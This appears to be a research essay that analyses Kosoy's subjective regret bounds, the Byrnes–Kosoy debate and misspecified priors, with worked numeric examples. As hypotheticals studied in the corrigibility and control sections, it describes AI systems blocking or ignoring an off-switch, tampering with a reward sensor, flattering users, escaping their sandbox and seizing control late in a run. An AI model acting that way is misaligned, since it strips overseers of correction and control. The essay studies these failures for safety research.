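*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes two people whose situations are mathematically identical. For one of them, Bob, an AI can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of conspiracy theories at −100. But if the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who values each further step of them at 100 and each step of being left alone at −100. If the AI stops, his original values return.

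An AI that scores each step by the values Bob has at that step will convert him if there are at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 10 + 10 + 10. Under Kosoy's definition, the original Bob judges the first action. He values being left alone for three steps at 30 and being converted at −300, so converting him has a Bellman error of 330.

The second person is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has more energy she is glad it did. The numbers are the same as Bob's, so nudging her also has an error of 330, and the AI should not do it. Many people would want the AI to protect Bob but nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of such a problem may not be enough to determine the right behavior.

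Kosoy's game includes the user's uncertainty about their own values, which this pair of examples leaves out. Diana may well believe that she already values exercise and that tiredness is hiding this from her. If so, the nudge gives her a better view of her own values, and the AI may go ahead. Bob has no such belief about conspiracy theories. This distinction can therefore separate the two cases, but only if people can say whether an experience would reveal their values or replace them.

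It is often unclear whether ordinary moral growth reveals a person's values or changes them. For example, a user who now keeps all their money might give much of it away after a month of volunteering. They think there is a probability p that volunteering would show them what they already value, and a probability 1 − p that it would change their values. By their present values, volunteering is worth p and staying at home is worth 1 − p, so the AI should encourage them to volunteer only if p is above 1/2. At p = 0.3, encouraging them has an error of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The user would give the money away in either case, so the AI could not tell which explanation was true by watching them afterwards.

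The result is worse for people who are sure of themselves. A slaveholder in 1800 might have been certain that he cared about his property and not at all about the people he enslaved. Under Kosoy's rule, an AI working for him should have kept him away from abolitionists. If they had changed his values anyway, the AI would have served and protected the new values just as firmly. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Kosoy's rule addresses the first danger well, but it addresses the second only if the user was already open to being wrong.

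Carroll and colleagues agree with part of Kosoy's distinction. They find it strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when only their beliefs about the world have. But they argue that separating beliefs from values in practice is very difficult and requires moral judgments. They also compare eight other standards for an AI whose user can change, and find that each one either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be very useful. One of their own proposals allows an action only if every self the user might become would prefer it to the AI doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, this rule allows the AI only to do nothing.

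Another option is to limit the amount of change without classifying it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats changing preferences as natural and restricts how far and how fast an AI may shift them, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. This would catch Bob's sudden conversion without anyone deciding what he really values. But it would also slow a good teacher, and a harmful change could stay within the limit if it were gradual enough.

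### Users whose answers are incoherent

Even with a different player for every history, the definition assumes that the user has definite beliefs at each moment. Kosoy concedes in a footnote that this is probably unrealistic, since a user can answer even non-manipulative questions differently depending on the order in which the AI asks them. Kosoy responds that incoherent beliefs have several equally plausible interpretations, and that learning any one of them should be good enough. The model would have to be more general, but the AI's learning problem should not become much harder.

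This is reasonable if the interpretations recommend similar actions, or if the AI can undo its choice. The two buttons are a harder case. Suppose the user gives world X a probability of 0.9 when the AI asks about button A first, and 0.1 when it asks about B first. Whichever button the AI presses, its regret is 0 under one interpretation and 0.8 under the other. Kosoy could fairly reply that neither interpretation is more correct, so the user has no settled view for the AI to violate. But the AI decides which question to ask first, so it can decide which button the user appears to favor.

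## What the bound proves when the AI's prior includes the user

The criterion is easiest to defend when the user has one coherent set of beliefs and the AI's prior includes it, and Kosoy thinks the criterion seems correct in that case. But a proof would normally bound the AI's average subjective regret over all the users its prior allows, while a particular user wants to know what the AI will do for them in the actual world. We can use the average bound to derive a bound for that user under their own beliefs, and then use that to derive a bound for the actual world. These derivations are not Kosoy's, but they need only Kosoy's definition and some arithmetic.

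### From the AI's prior to the actual user

Let ε be the AI's average subjective regret over its prior, and let p be the probability that this prior gives to the actual user's beliefs and values. As with ordinary regret, no possible user can have a negative regret, so the actual user's share of the average, which is p times their own regret, can be at most ε. This means that

Regret for the actual user ≤ ε/p

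If ε = 0.0001 and p = 1/1000, the limit is 0.1. An AI could reach this limit by serving 999 of 1,000 equally likely users perfectly and leaving the last one 0.1 short of what they could have had.

Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound ε/p rules nothing out if p is no larger than ε. At p = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, ε/p is about 105. Priors that favor simple hypotheses often give a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ to a hypothesis that takes n bits to describe. A description of what a person believes and values would take far more than 20 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary computer text.

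The guarantee still holds in the long-planning limit, as it does for ordinary Bayesian regret, but the AI may have to plan very far ahead before ε/p is small enough to be a useful bound. Suppose ε = 10 × (1 − γ). To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 for the user at p = 2⁻²⁰, the AI would need an effective horizon of about 480 million steps, which is 15 years at one step per second.

An algorithm may do better than this worst case. In the game with dangerous questions, an AI that asked its question at a risk of r = 0.01 had an average regret of 0.009. Each of the two possible users had a probability of 1/2, so the worst case ε/p was 0.018, but the regret was 0.009 for both users.

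The actual user can also benefit from the probability the prior gives to similar users. Suppose every user in a group shares the actual user's values and, under every policy, assigns each event a probability within d of the actual user's. If the group has total probability P in the prior, at least one member has a regret of at most ε/P, and the actual user's regret is at most 2d higher than that member's. With ε = 0.0001, P = 1/100 and d = 0.02, the actual user's regret is at most 0.05. However, the probabilities must be close over whole histories, and small differences at each step can add up to a large difference over a million steps.

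### From the user's beliefs to the world

Now let ε be the limit on the actual user's own regret, after any division by p, and let q be the probability that the user gives to the true world. The AI can still fall short of the reference policy by more than ε/q in the true world, because the reference policy is best only on average over the worlds the user considers possible. The AI may beat it in some of them, and those gains can offset a large loss in the true one.

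For example, suppose button A now earns 0.68 in world X and nothing in world Y, while button B earns nothing in X and 1 in Y. A user who gives X a probability of 0.6 expects 0.408 from A and 0.4 from B, so an AI that presses B has a subjective regret of only 0.008. If X is the true world, dividing this regret by q would give a shortfall of at most 0.013, but the AI actually earns 0.68 less than the reference policy.

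To get a correct limit, let D be the shortfall in the true world. The other worlds have a total probability of 1 − q, and the AI can beat the reference policy by at most 1 in each of them. The user's regret is therefore at least qD − (1 − q). Since it is also at most ε,

D ≤ (ε + 1 − q)/q

| Probability q that the user gives the true world | Limit on the shortfall at ε = 0.01 | Limit on the shortfall at ε = 0 |
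|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | none | none |

Reducing the AI's regret from 0.01 to 0 barely changes most of these limits, because they come mainly from the user's uncertainty. The limits also apply if we compare the AI's policy with one chosen with knowledge of the true world. Under the user's beliefs, that policy also outperforms the AI's by at most ε, so the same derivation still holds.

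The user's uncertainty matters much less if mistakes can be undone. Let G be the amount the user would expect to gain by learning the truth before the first move. No policy can do better in any world than one that knows which world it is in, so the AI's shortfall from such a policy is never negative. The shortfall averages at most G + ε under the user's beliefs, so it is at most (G + ε)/q in a world to which the user gives probability q. For the two slot machines at γ = 0.9999, G is at most 0.00097. If the user thinks each machine is equally likely to be the better one and ε = 0.001, the AI falls short of a policy that knows the better machine by at most about 0.004. For the original two buttons at even odds, G is 0.5 and there is still no guarantee.

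No real user assigns much probability to a complete description of the world. But q can also be the probability of a broad claim, such as "button A leads to Heaven". The formulas then limit the average shortfall over all the worlds where the claim is true, weighted by the probability the user assigns to each.

A subjective regret bound proves that the AI is faithful to the user's judgement. It guarantees good outcomes only to the extent that the judgement is sound, and even a prior that gives the truth some probability can be misleading.

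### Which dangers the bound excludes

The guarantee can be stronger for a specific act that the user would recognize as harmful. Suppose that whenever the AI has a chance to commit the act, the user's beliefs at that point imply a loss of at least L compared with the best available action. Such losses are Bellman errors, which are never negative and, for a user who updates by Bayes' theorem, add up on average to the AI's subjective regret. If x is the probability that the AI ever commits the act, its regret is at least xL, so

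x ≤ ε/L

At ε = 0.01 and L = 0.5, the probability of the disastrous act under the user's beliefs is at most 2%. Because probabilities are never negative, we can divide this limit by q to get a limit for the true world, which is about 3.3% at q = 0.6. A user who is unsure about much else can therefore still rely on the AI to avoid an act they know to be disastrous.

The timing of the act also matters, because L is a share of the total discounted utility. At γ = 0.999, everything after step 4,603 carries only 1% of the weight. An AI could behave perfectly until then and seize control at the next step, and its regret would be no more than 0.01. A higher γ makes this point come later, but for any fixed γ and ε above 0, there is a time after which the bound rules out no behavior.

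Suppose the user tries to turn the AI off, expecting a utility of 0.7 if the AI stops and 0.4 if it blocks the off-switch. Blocking would lower the user's expected utility by 0.3, so a regret bound of ε = 0.01 limits the probability of blocking to 3.3%. If the user instead expected 0.69 after a blocked switch, the loss would be only 0.01, and the bound would not rule out blocking. The protection depends on how much utility the user expects to lose, and the bound gives the user no separate right to turn the AI off.

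Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines when an AI will be corrigible if it shares its user's utility function but is unsure what that function is. In the simplest game, the AI can act, shut down for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the user decide. A user who knows the action's value and never makes mistakes will stop only harmful actions, so the AI loses nothing by asking. Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth 1 with probability 0.95 and −1 otherwise. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.90, and asking has an expected value of 0.95.

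If the user mistakenly stops a good action 10% of the time, asking is worth only 0.855, so the AI does better by acting without permission. It would also skip the question if the user's attention were valuable enough. In repeated play, if the user rejects the AI's first proposal with 99 rounds left, the AI may ignore the shutdown command and wait to propose something else. Letting the user answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes the repeated-play problem, because a user who still chooses "shut down" has no better action in mind.

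*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes the way these AIs fail as somewhat reassuring, since they mostly pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to carry out the action the user rejected. But even in these games, the AI is pursuing its user's utility as well as it can. Low regret and obedience are different properties, and an AI can sometimes reduce its average regret by obeying less.

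An AI can't lower its subjective regret by changing what the user believes, because regret is measured using the beliefs the user already had. But the AI must still be able to tell an honest answer from a manipulated one. If its prior contains two users who would give the same answer to a leading question, one sincerely and the other under pressure, it can't tell from the answer which user it has and needs a safer source of evidence. The bound also protects users only from influence they consider harmful, so someone who sees nothing wrong with being flattered gets no protection from flattery.

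Whether a regret bound rules out corrupting the reward depends on what the utility function refers to. Suppose an AI earns a reward of 1 at every step when a thermometer reads 20 °C. It can heat the room or put the thermometer in warm water. If the water works faster, a policy with no regret has to use the water, so proving that the AI has low regret would prove that it cheats. The bound excludes cheating only if the utility depends on the room's actual temperature, which the AI can't observe directly. In a reply published within *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Kosoy agrees that researchers need to understand how agents can have utility functions that depend on unobservable quantities.

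These limits apply only to actions on the AI's official list. If the program breaks into its own operating system and sends messages over the internet, the regret calculation leaves that out because it was never on the list. Byrnes treats this as a loophole that Kosoy's approach has to close separately. One of Kosoy's suggestions is to run the AI under homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

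### Whether to prove corrigibility indirectly

Kosoy starts with a property that would make an AI safe and then looks for algorithms that provably have it. Byrnes starts with an algorithm that might become very capable, such as the one the human brain uses, and asks how to make it safe. Byrnes doesn't think this difference matters much, since both approaches could lead to the same theorem. But they disagree about what the proof would contain. Byrnes expects much of it to be about how the AI might deceive people or seize its off-switch, which a regret bound would barely cover.

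Byrnes can't point to a specific flaw in the indirect argument, but suspects that it hides the hard part of the problem because "it seems too easy". Byrnes thinks it looks extremely difficult to make any realistic design for a very capable AI provably corrigible, but in this argument corrigibility is a by-product of ordinary learning theory.

Kosoy answers with an analogy to cryptography. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure if some mathematical assumption holds, such as that a certain function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. They don't have to list every possible attack, because the proof covers them all within the model's assumptions. Kosoy expects safe AI protocols to take just as much work and to rest on assumptions that nobody can prove. Kosoy also uses the failures that worry Byrnes to check whether a model has accidentally assumed a problem away.

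The analogy with cryptography answers the complaint that the argument is too easy, but it is less reassuring about the assumptions. Cryptographers can state their assumptions in a line or two and have spent decades trying to break them. A subjective regret bound relies on assumptions about a person's beliefs and the AI's prior, and the conditions for the off-switch, the user and the thermometer show how much depends on getting these right.

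Other researchers have tried to define control directly. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines "shutdown instructability" and proves that it implies appropriate shutdown behavior, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the safety terms separate from the reward for performance and proves that the higher-ranked terms still dominate when the AI has learned them only approximately. A rule like this can protect the off-switch even when the user expects to lose only 0.01 if the AI blocks it. But the AI still has to learn what counts as a violation, and the paper names learning the safety terms accurately as the main remaining challenge. The direct approach therefore also needs assumptions about learning, though they cover less than everything the user believes and values.

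Byrnes also has a more specific objection. Suppose that a certain kind of advanced AI performs badly whenever it revises its basic concepts, unless its designers add a particular safeguard. There can't be a general proof that AIs of this kind have low regret, because the ones without the safeguard don't. Any valid proof would have to use the safeguard and therefore discuss the problem it solves. The logic is correct, but whether the objection applies depends on whether capable AIs need safeguards of this kind.

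Byrnes thinks they do because of how an AI would have to learn. To invent concepts that no human has thought of, an AI has to try out ideas, find out much later which were useful, and learn from experience which lines of thought to pursue, much as a player learns a video game. Adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses on a list isn't enough. Byrnes calls this trial-and-error process "RL-on-thoughts". Such a system would set itself subgoals, plan ahead and study its own thinking. It might then work out that controlling its off-switch would help it to go on learning, and act on that before anyone had used its model of the world. On this view, building a good enough prior is almost as hard as the whole safety problem, and a regret bound that takes the prior for granted doesn't cover the dangers that arise while the prior is being built.

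Kosoy agrees that advanced AIs will have to learn how to think, and says that Turing reinforcement learning, the theory of metacognitive agents, is an attempt to formalize this. Kosoy also argues that a Bayesian framework does have room for an AI with the wrong goals. The wrong goals would appear as malign hypotheses in the prior, which make good predictions for a while in order to steer the AI later. Finally, Kosoy says the proposal describes a class of properties that an algorithm of any kind might have, rather than one simple class of algorithms, as Byrnes describes it.

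In a comment on the post, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have a Bayesian regret that goes to 0 relative to some natural prior. Kosoy thinks this is true even of deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret falls. If so, Byrnes can't dismiss regret bounds as irrelevant to realistic systems. But the limit ε/p depends on how much probability the prior gives the user, so a user who doesn't know the prior can't tell how much the bound guarantees, and it guarantees nothing if that probability is zero.

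Byrnes and Kosoy both want theorems, and both accept that a proof of low regret would rule out any behavior that causes high regret. They disagree about whether anyone can prove such a bound for a very capable AI without first solving the problems it is supposed to cover. The clearest way to settle this would be to prove a bound for an AI that invents its own concepts with a realistic amount of computing power, in a world that contains an off-switch and a user the AI could manipulate. If the proof needed only general assumptions about learning, Byrnes would be wrong about what such proofs must contain. Byrnes would be right if the proof worked only after the AI's designers had ruled out harmful goals arising in its own thinking, and the indirect route would then save little work. A proof that every AI in some broad and capable class has high regret without a specific safeguard would also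 support Byrnes.

CORAL is working on parts of this. Kosoy hopes that the theory of metacognitive agents will also describe agents that improve themselves. Another CORAL project, compositional learning theory, studies how learning algorithms exploit the way complicated things are made of simpler parts. It may explain which hypotheses deep learning favors, which would help identify the unknown prior. Experiments could also test Byrnes's factual claim by checking whether AIs develop goals of their own while still learning how the world works.

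## How the guarantee fails when the prior leaves the user out

The limit ε/p on a user's regret disappears if p, the probability that the AI's prior gives to that user's beliefs and values, is zero. Kosoy notes this deficiency in the dynamically subjective bound, and the simpler bound for users with fixed beliefs shares it. When the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model accurately, "the regret bound guarantees nothing".

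Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that the setting is realizable, as *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) does. That assumption is harder to accept when the AI has to model everything a person believes. Kosoy thinks an AI without an accurate model may still capture some features of the user's beliefs and make good use of them. But those features may not include the one it needs to avoid a disaster. Kosoy's remedy is a separate limit on harm. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens the realizability assumption by using hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

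### The warning lamp

Suppose an AI chooses between two actions at every step. Action A always gives a reward of 0.6. Action B gives 0.9, except when a warning lamp is on, which happens at random on 10% of steps. The user believes that taking B while the lamp is on reduces the reward to zero for that step and every later one. The AI can see the lamp, but every hypothesis in its prior describes a user who thinks each action has a fixed average reward, whether or not the lamp is on.

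The AI learns what the user believes by asking questions, which carries no penalty or risk. It asks for the average reward per step from each action, and the user truthfully answers 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81 for B and 0.6 for A. For any user in the AI's prior, these two answers are all the AI needs, so it takes B at every step. Its subjective regret, averaged over its own prior, is zero.

Now let V be the expected utility of always taking B under the actual user's beliefs. With probability 0.9 the lamp is off, and the AI earns 0.9 and faces the same situation one step later. With probability 0.1 the lamp is on, and the AI earns nothing ever again. This gives

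V = 0.9 × [0.9(1 − γ) + γV], so V = 0.81(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.9γ)

| Policy | Expected utility for the user at γ = 0.99 | Subjective regret |
|---|---|---|
| B when the lamp is off, A when it is on | 0.87 | 0 |
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Always B | 0.07 | 0.80 |

Planning further ahead makes the outcome worse here, whereas with the two slot machines it made the loss from a mistake disappear. Always taking B is worth 0.43 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.008 at γ = 0.999, because the lamp comes on after ten steps on average and an AI that plans further ahead has more to lose when it does.

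The user hid nothing, and the AI reasoned correctly from its hypotheses. One more question about B's payoff when the lamp is on would have prevented the disaster, but the AI had no reason to ask it because the answer would again have been 0.81 under all of its hypotheses.

A gap like this can also remove an AI's reason to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) studies an AI that learns its user's values but may have the wrong formula for how the user's reward depends on them. If an action is worthwhile under every version of the formula the AI considers, an order to stop gives it no reason to change its plan.

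### Strong enough to do harm

In the world with the lamp, the result gets much worse before it gets better as AIs become more capable. The weakest of three AIs can't operate the machine that B requires, so it always takes A and gets 0.6. The second can operate the machine but has only the crude hypotheses, and gets 0.07. The third also has a hypothesis in which the lamp matters, so it asks about the lamp and gets 0.87. The second AI is in what Kosoy calls a dangerous zone, where an AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not powerful enough to know that it shouldn't.

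Kosoy therefore describes the bound as "not robust to scaling down". The idea comes from Scott Garrabrant's essay *Robustness to scale*, which calls a design robust to scaling down if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being sufficiently powerful. Garrabrant thinks designers may be able to make a weakened system fail gracefully, though he doesn't expect it to keep working. The essay's example is an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on that. It does what they want if its predictions are perfect, but if they are poor, its errors can multiply as it builds predictions on other predictions, until it is pursuing what looks like a random goal. A commenter compares such systems to a guard dog that attacks a police officer because it doesn't understand the uniform, a problem people deal with by training the dog or keeping it on a leash.

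Another commenter is less worried about scaling down, because developers could check by experiment that the relevant part of a system is well above the level at which the whole would fail. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the experiment includes the right cases. The second AI could correctly predict all of the user's answers to a thousand questions about average rewards. Only a question about the lamp would expose the problem, and testers who knew to ask it could have added the lamp to the AI's hypotheses instead.

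### Wrong probabilities for the right hypotheses

Errors in a prior often do much less harm than this. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) show in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that one common kind of error does only gradual damage. They study Thompson sampling, in which the agent at each step picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

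In this setting, the environment is drawn at random from a true prior, and the agent runs Thompson sampling for H steps with a different prior. The distance ε between the two priors is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's expected total reward differs by at most 2H²ε from what it would earn with the true prior.

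One factor of H comes from the chance that the two agents' histories differ. The wrong prior makes a different action slightly more likely at every step, so the chance of any difference over H steps is at most 2Hε. The other factor of H is the most the agent can lose once the histories differ. The loss is therefore at most a fraction 2Hε of the largest possible total. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.2% for 10 steps, 20% for 1,000 steps, and 100% for 5,000 steps, at which point it no longer rules out any loss.

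Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the H² can't be improved in general. When there are many more actions than steps, some pairs of priors lead to a loss of about H²ε/2. Part of this sensitivity comes from Thompson sampling, which picks a new hypothesis at every step. An agent that followed the Bayes-optimal policy for its wrong prior would lose at most a share of 2ε compared with the best policy for the true prior. This follows from the same reasoning that gave the limit of 2d for an AI whose beliefs are close to its user's.

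Short interactions matter because they limit the damage from any one mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a news site that can show each new visitor only a few articles before the visitor leaves. Each visitor also begins a new interaction, so the site can use data from earlier visitors to improve its prior for later ones. In one of their models, the number of visitors needed to reduce the error to ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many visitors. In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per episode, an agent that spent 5,000 episodes estimating the prior then did about as well as one that had the true prior from the start.

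The lamp example has no fresh starts, and its AI assigns the actual user a probability of zero. For a population of users like this one, ε is 1, the largest value it can have, so the bound is useless. Simchowitz and colleagues distinguish their problem from one in which the hypotheses give the wrong probabilities for what the agent will observe.

Resets would help even this AI. If everything restarted after five steps, always taking B would earn an average of 0.66 per step, still more than A's 0.6. With ten-step episodes, the average would fall to 0.53. An AI that learned from its rewards instead of the user's answers would then notice that B earned less than A and could switch back, even if it never understood the lamp.

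We can separate the effect of the missing hypothesis from the effect of the trap by changing what happens when the AI takes B while the lamp is on. In the first column of regrets below, doing so earns no reward for that step but does no lasting harm.

| How often the lamp is on | Regret if the harm lasts one step | Regret if it is permanent, γ = 0.99 | Regret if it is permanent, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
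| 10% of steps | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 1% of steps | 0.006 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 0.1% of steps | 0.0006 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The AI's model of the user has the same gap in every column. When the harm is temporary, the regret is small and proportional to how often the gap matters. When the harm is permanent, making the lamp rarer only delays it, and a patient enough AI still loses nearly everything.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a regret bound that covers models wrong in this deeper way. If an agent plans as well as it can with its model, its true regret is at most twice the model's prediction error times the largest possible regret, which grows as 1/(1 − γ) when utility is unscaled. But the bound uses the prediction error under whichever policy makes it largest, so a model can be accurate about everything the agent has tried and still have a large error, as the AI's model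 does for taking B with the lamp on.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

More evidence may not correct an agent whose hypotheses are all false. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such an agent can settle on a wrong model that its data never contradict, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out what Thompson sampling does in the simplest case, with two actions and two models. Its applications include a firm setting a price.

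Suppose a shop can charge 4 or 6, and considers two models of demand. The low-demand model predicts sales of 8 minus the price, which would make 4 the better price. The high-demand model predicts 12 minus the price, which would make 6 better. Actual sales average 15 minus twice the price, so both models underestimate how strongly customers react to prices.

| Price | Sales predicted by the low-demand model | Sales predicted by the high-demand model | Actual average sales | Actual revenue |
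|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 28 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 18 |

When the shop charges 6, its sales are closer to the low-demand model, under which the best price is 4, so evidence for that model builds up until the shop switches to 4. Its sales are then closer to the high-demand model, under which the best price is 6, so it eventually switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. The evidence is equally strong in both directions, so in the long run the shop charges each price half the time and earns an average of 5 less per period than it would by always charging 4.

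If both models overestimate customers' sensitivity to prices, each price can instead produce evidence for the model that recommends it. The shop then settles permanently on one price, and which one depends on early luck. Dai and colleagues describe a third case, in which one model fits better at both prices and the agent comes to believe it, whether or not the price it recommends is a good one.

The shop can change its price at any time, so it faces no trap, but its average loss may never go to zero. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) finds a similar lasting penalty for agents that predict missing outcomes with an imperfect model. Their loss per period includes a term for the model's error that doesn't vanish with time, and a related result shows that such a term is generally unavoidable. The paper adds that Thompson sampling can be very sensitive to a prior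 that underrates the best action, because the agent may then rarely try it.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the same economic theory to language models. In their account, an AI flatters users because its model of the world doesn't distinguish a user's approval from the accuracy of an answer. Agreeing with the user brings approval, which the AI takes as evidence that agreeing is right. They tested six families of language models and found regions of safe and unsafe behavior that matched the theory. They propose to call an AI safe only if every behavior it could sustain, given its possible models and the evidence its actions produce, is aligned.

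Unlike a regret bound, this definition applies even when none of the AI's models is true. But it concerns what the AI might keep doing in the long run, so an AI that causes one irreversible disaster and behaves well afterward could satisfy it.

### Wrong models of people

An AI that infers its user's values from their behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, also needs a model of how people's actions follow from their values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this model will never be entirely right outside very narrow domains, because a complete one would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology. An imperfect model is safe to use only if small errors in it lead to small errors in the inferred values.

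*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in an AI's model of human behavior can cause a large error in the values it infers. When actions vary continuously, one can take any such model and any record of someone's actions and construct a person who differs from the model as little as one likes, but whose values the AI infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person's behavior differs from the model only at the exact actions in the record, so Hong and colleagues think the case is unlikely to arise in practice.

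Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for people whose choices depend on their values in a regular way. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more attractive should never lead someone who already prefers chocolate to choose vanilla. For such people, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model of their behavior. Experiments with simulated biases and real human players were consistent with this result, although the researchers also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

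This second result averages the model's error over the situations the person gets into, so it gives little weight to rare ones. An AI could have an excellent model of its user by this measure and still be wrong about the lamp. Hong and colleagues do not try to bound how well the AI will then perform in a new environment, because in some environments, such as those with traps, a small error about values causes a large loss.

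Later papers find that guarantees fail gradually in other settings, provided the initial error is limited. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task biases the result, but the guarantees otherwise hold with larger constants. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that a learner's inaccurate beliefs about things it can't observe directly add a separate term to the error in the reward it learns.

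Other errors are more serious. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) considers a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst, by their own values, of the options the robot thinks they had, and the robot concludes that they want the opposite of what they actually want. Skalse and Abate's earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that nearly all the standard models are sensitive to mistakes about how much people discount the future. For example, someone might choose a benefit of 0.6 now over another benefit ten steps later. An AI that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that the later benefit is worth at most 0.66. If the person's discount factor is really 0.9, it could be worth as much as 1.72.

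Weaker assumptions about people reduce the risk of this kind of mistake, but the AI then learns less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the person is learning to act well and that their regret becomes negligible. Under that assumption, an observer can generally identify only the person's preferred action in each situation. An AI that watched the user choose A rather than B whenever the lamp was on would learn to do the same. It wouldn't learn whether B was slightly worse or ruinous, which it would need to know if A ever became harder to do.

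An AI doesn't always need an exact model of people's beliefs to learn what they value. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study people who judge an AI's behavior from incomplete observations. In one case, evaluators praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the AI knew what the evaluators believed they had seen, it could correctly infer that they like grasping. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify such beliefs exactly. They prove that a different model is good enough if the feedback is rich enough to identify the values and the model "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows.

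Covering is a weaker requirement than exactness, but the lamp example still fails it. A model with one average reward for each action can't represent a user who cares about the lamp, however much feedback the AI receives. A model with separate rewards for the lamp being on and off could represent this user, even if it described the situation in terms the user would never use. Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build covering models from the internal representations of large AI models.

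An error in learned values can also grow when an AI starts to act on them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a model of people's preferences can fit all the existing data and still be unreliable in the cases that a powerful optimizer seeks out. It lists the question of when such optimization remains safe as one of the field's most important open problems.

### Whether capability brings the right hypotheses

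Kosoy's Delegative Reinforcement Learning lets an AI hand decisions to a human adviser. In a discussion of it, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that such an algorithm needs the right set of hypotheses to begin with, and that finding them seems to be the main difficulty.

Kosoy replied that any highly capable AI will need such a prior anyway. An AI powerful enough to cause or prevent an existential catastrophe has to build sophisticated models of a world that includes people, so also having to model its adviser adds little difficulty. Kosoy expects the prior to resemble the universal prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and favors simple ones, but to allow efficient computation.

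Shah was not convinced, and thought it seemed likely that many more hypotheses would lead to capable behavior than to behavior that is both capable and safe. Shah also doubted that future AIs would have an explicit prior, or that their implicit one would resemble the universal prior. Kosoy does not think it matters whether the prior is explicit, because Kosoy uses "prior" to mean roughly whichever probability distribution gives an algorithm its best regret bound.

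The lamp example partly supports Kosoy. Suppose the AI's prior now gives a probability q to the actual user, for whom taking B with the lamp on is ruinous, and the rest to a user for whom the lamp makes no difference. Both users say that B pays 0.81 on average. When the lamp first comes on, the AI can take B or spend one step asking about the lamp:

- Taking B has an expected utility of 0.81(1 − q).
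- Asking has an expected utility of γ[0.81(1 − q) + 0.87q].

Asking is better than taking B if q is above 0.93% at γ = 0.99, or above 0.093% at γ = 0.999. The prior can favor a false hypothesis as long as it gives the truth enough weight to make asking worthwhile, and a more patient AI needs less weight. If a capable AI's prior includes every reasonably simple hypothesis, it will include one as simple as "the lamp means ruin".

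But people's actual beliefs and values are much less simple. If q were one in a million, the AI would ask only if γ were about 0.999999, which means planning roughly a million steps ahead. An AI with a lower γ would take B even though its prior included the truth.

Kosoy's reply also concerns AIs that are already extremely capable, and those in the dangerous zone are not. An AI may be able to do great harm with very little understanding of people, for example if someone gives it control of a dangerous machine, or if it is brilliant at chemistry but poor at psychology. Kosoy's own warning about the dangerous zone assumes that such AIs are possible.

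Even an AI that predicts people well may not know what they believe about a situation that has never come up. In the lamp example, the hypothesis that ignores the lamp predicts the user's answers about averages just as well as the true one and takes less computation. An AI with limited computing power could drop the true hypothesis and lose no accuracy on anything it had seen. This fits Shah's suspicion that a prior can be good enough for capable behavior without being good enough for safe behavior.

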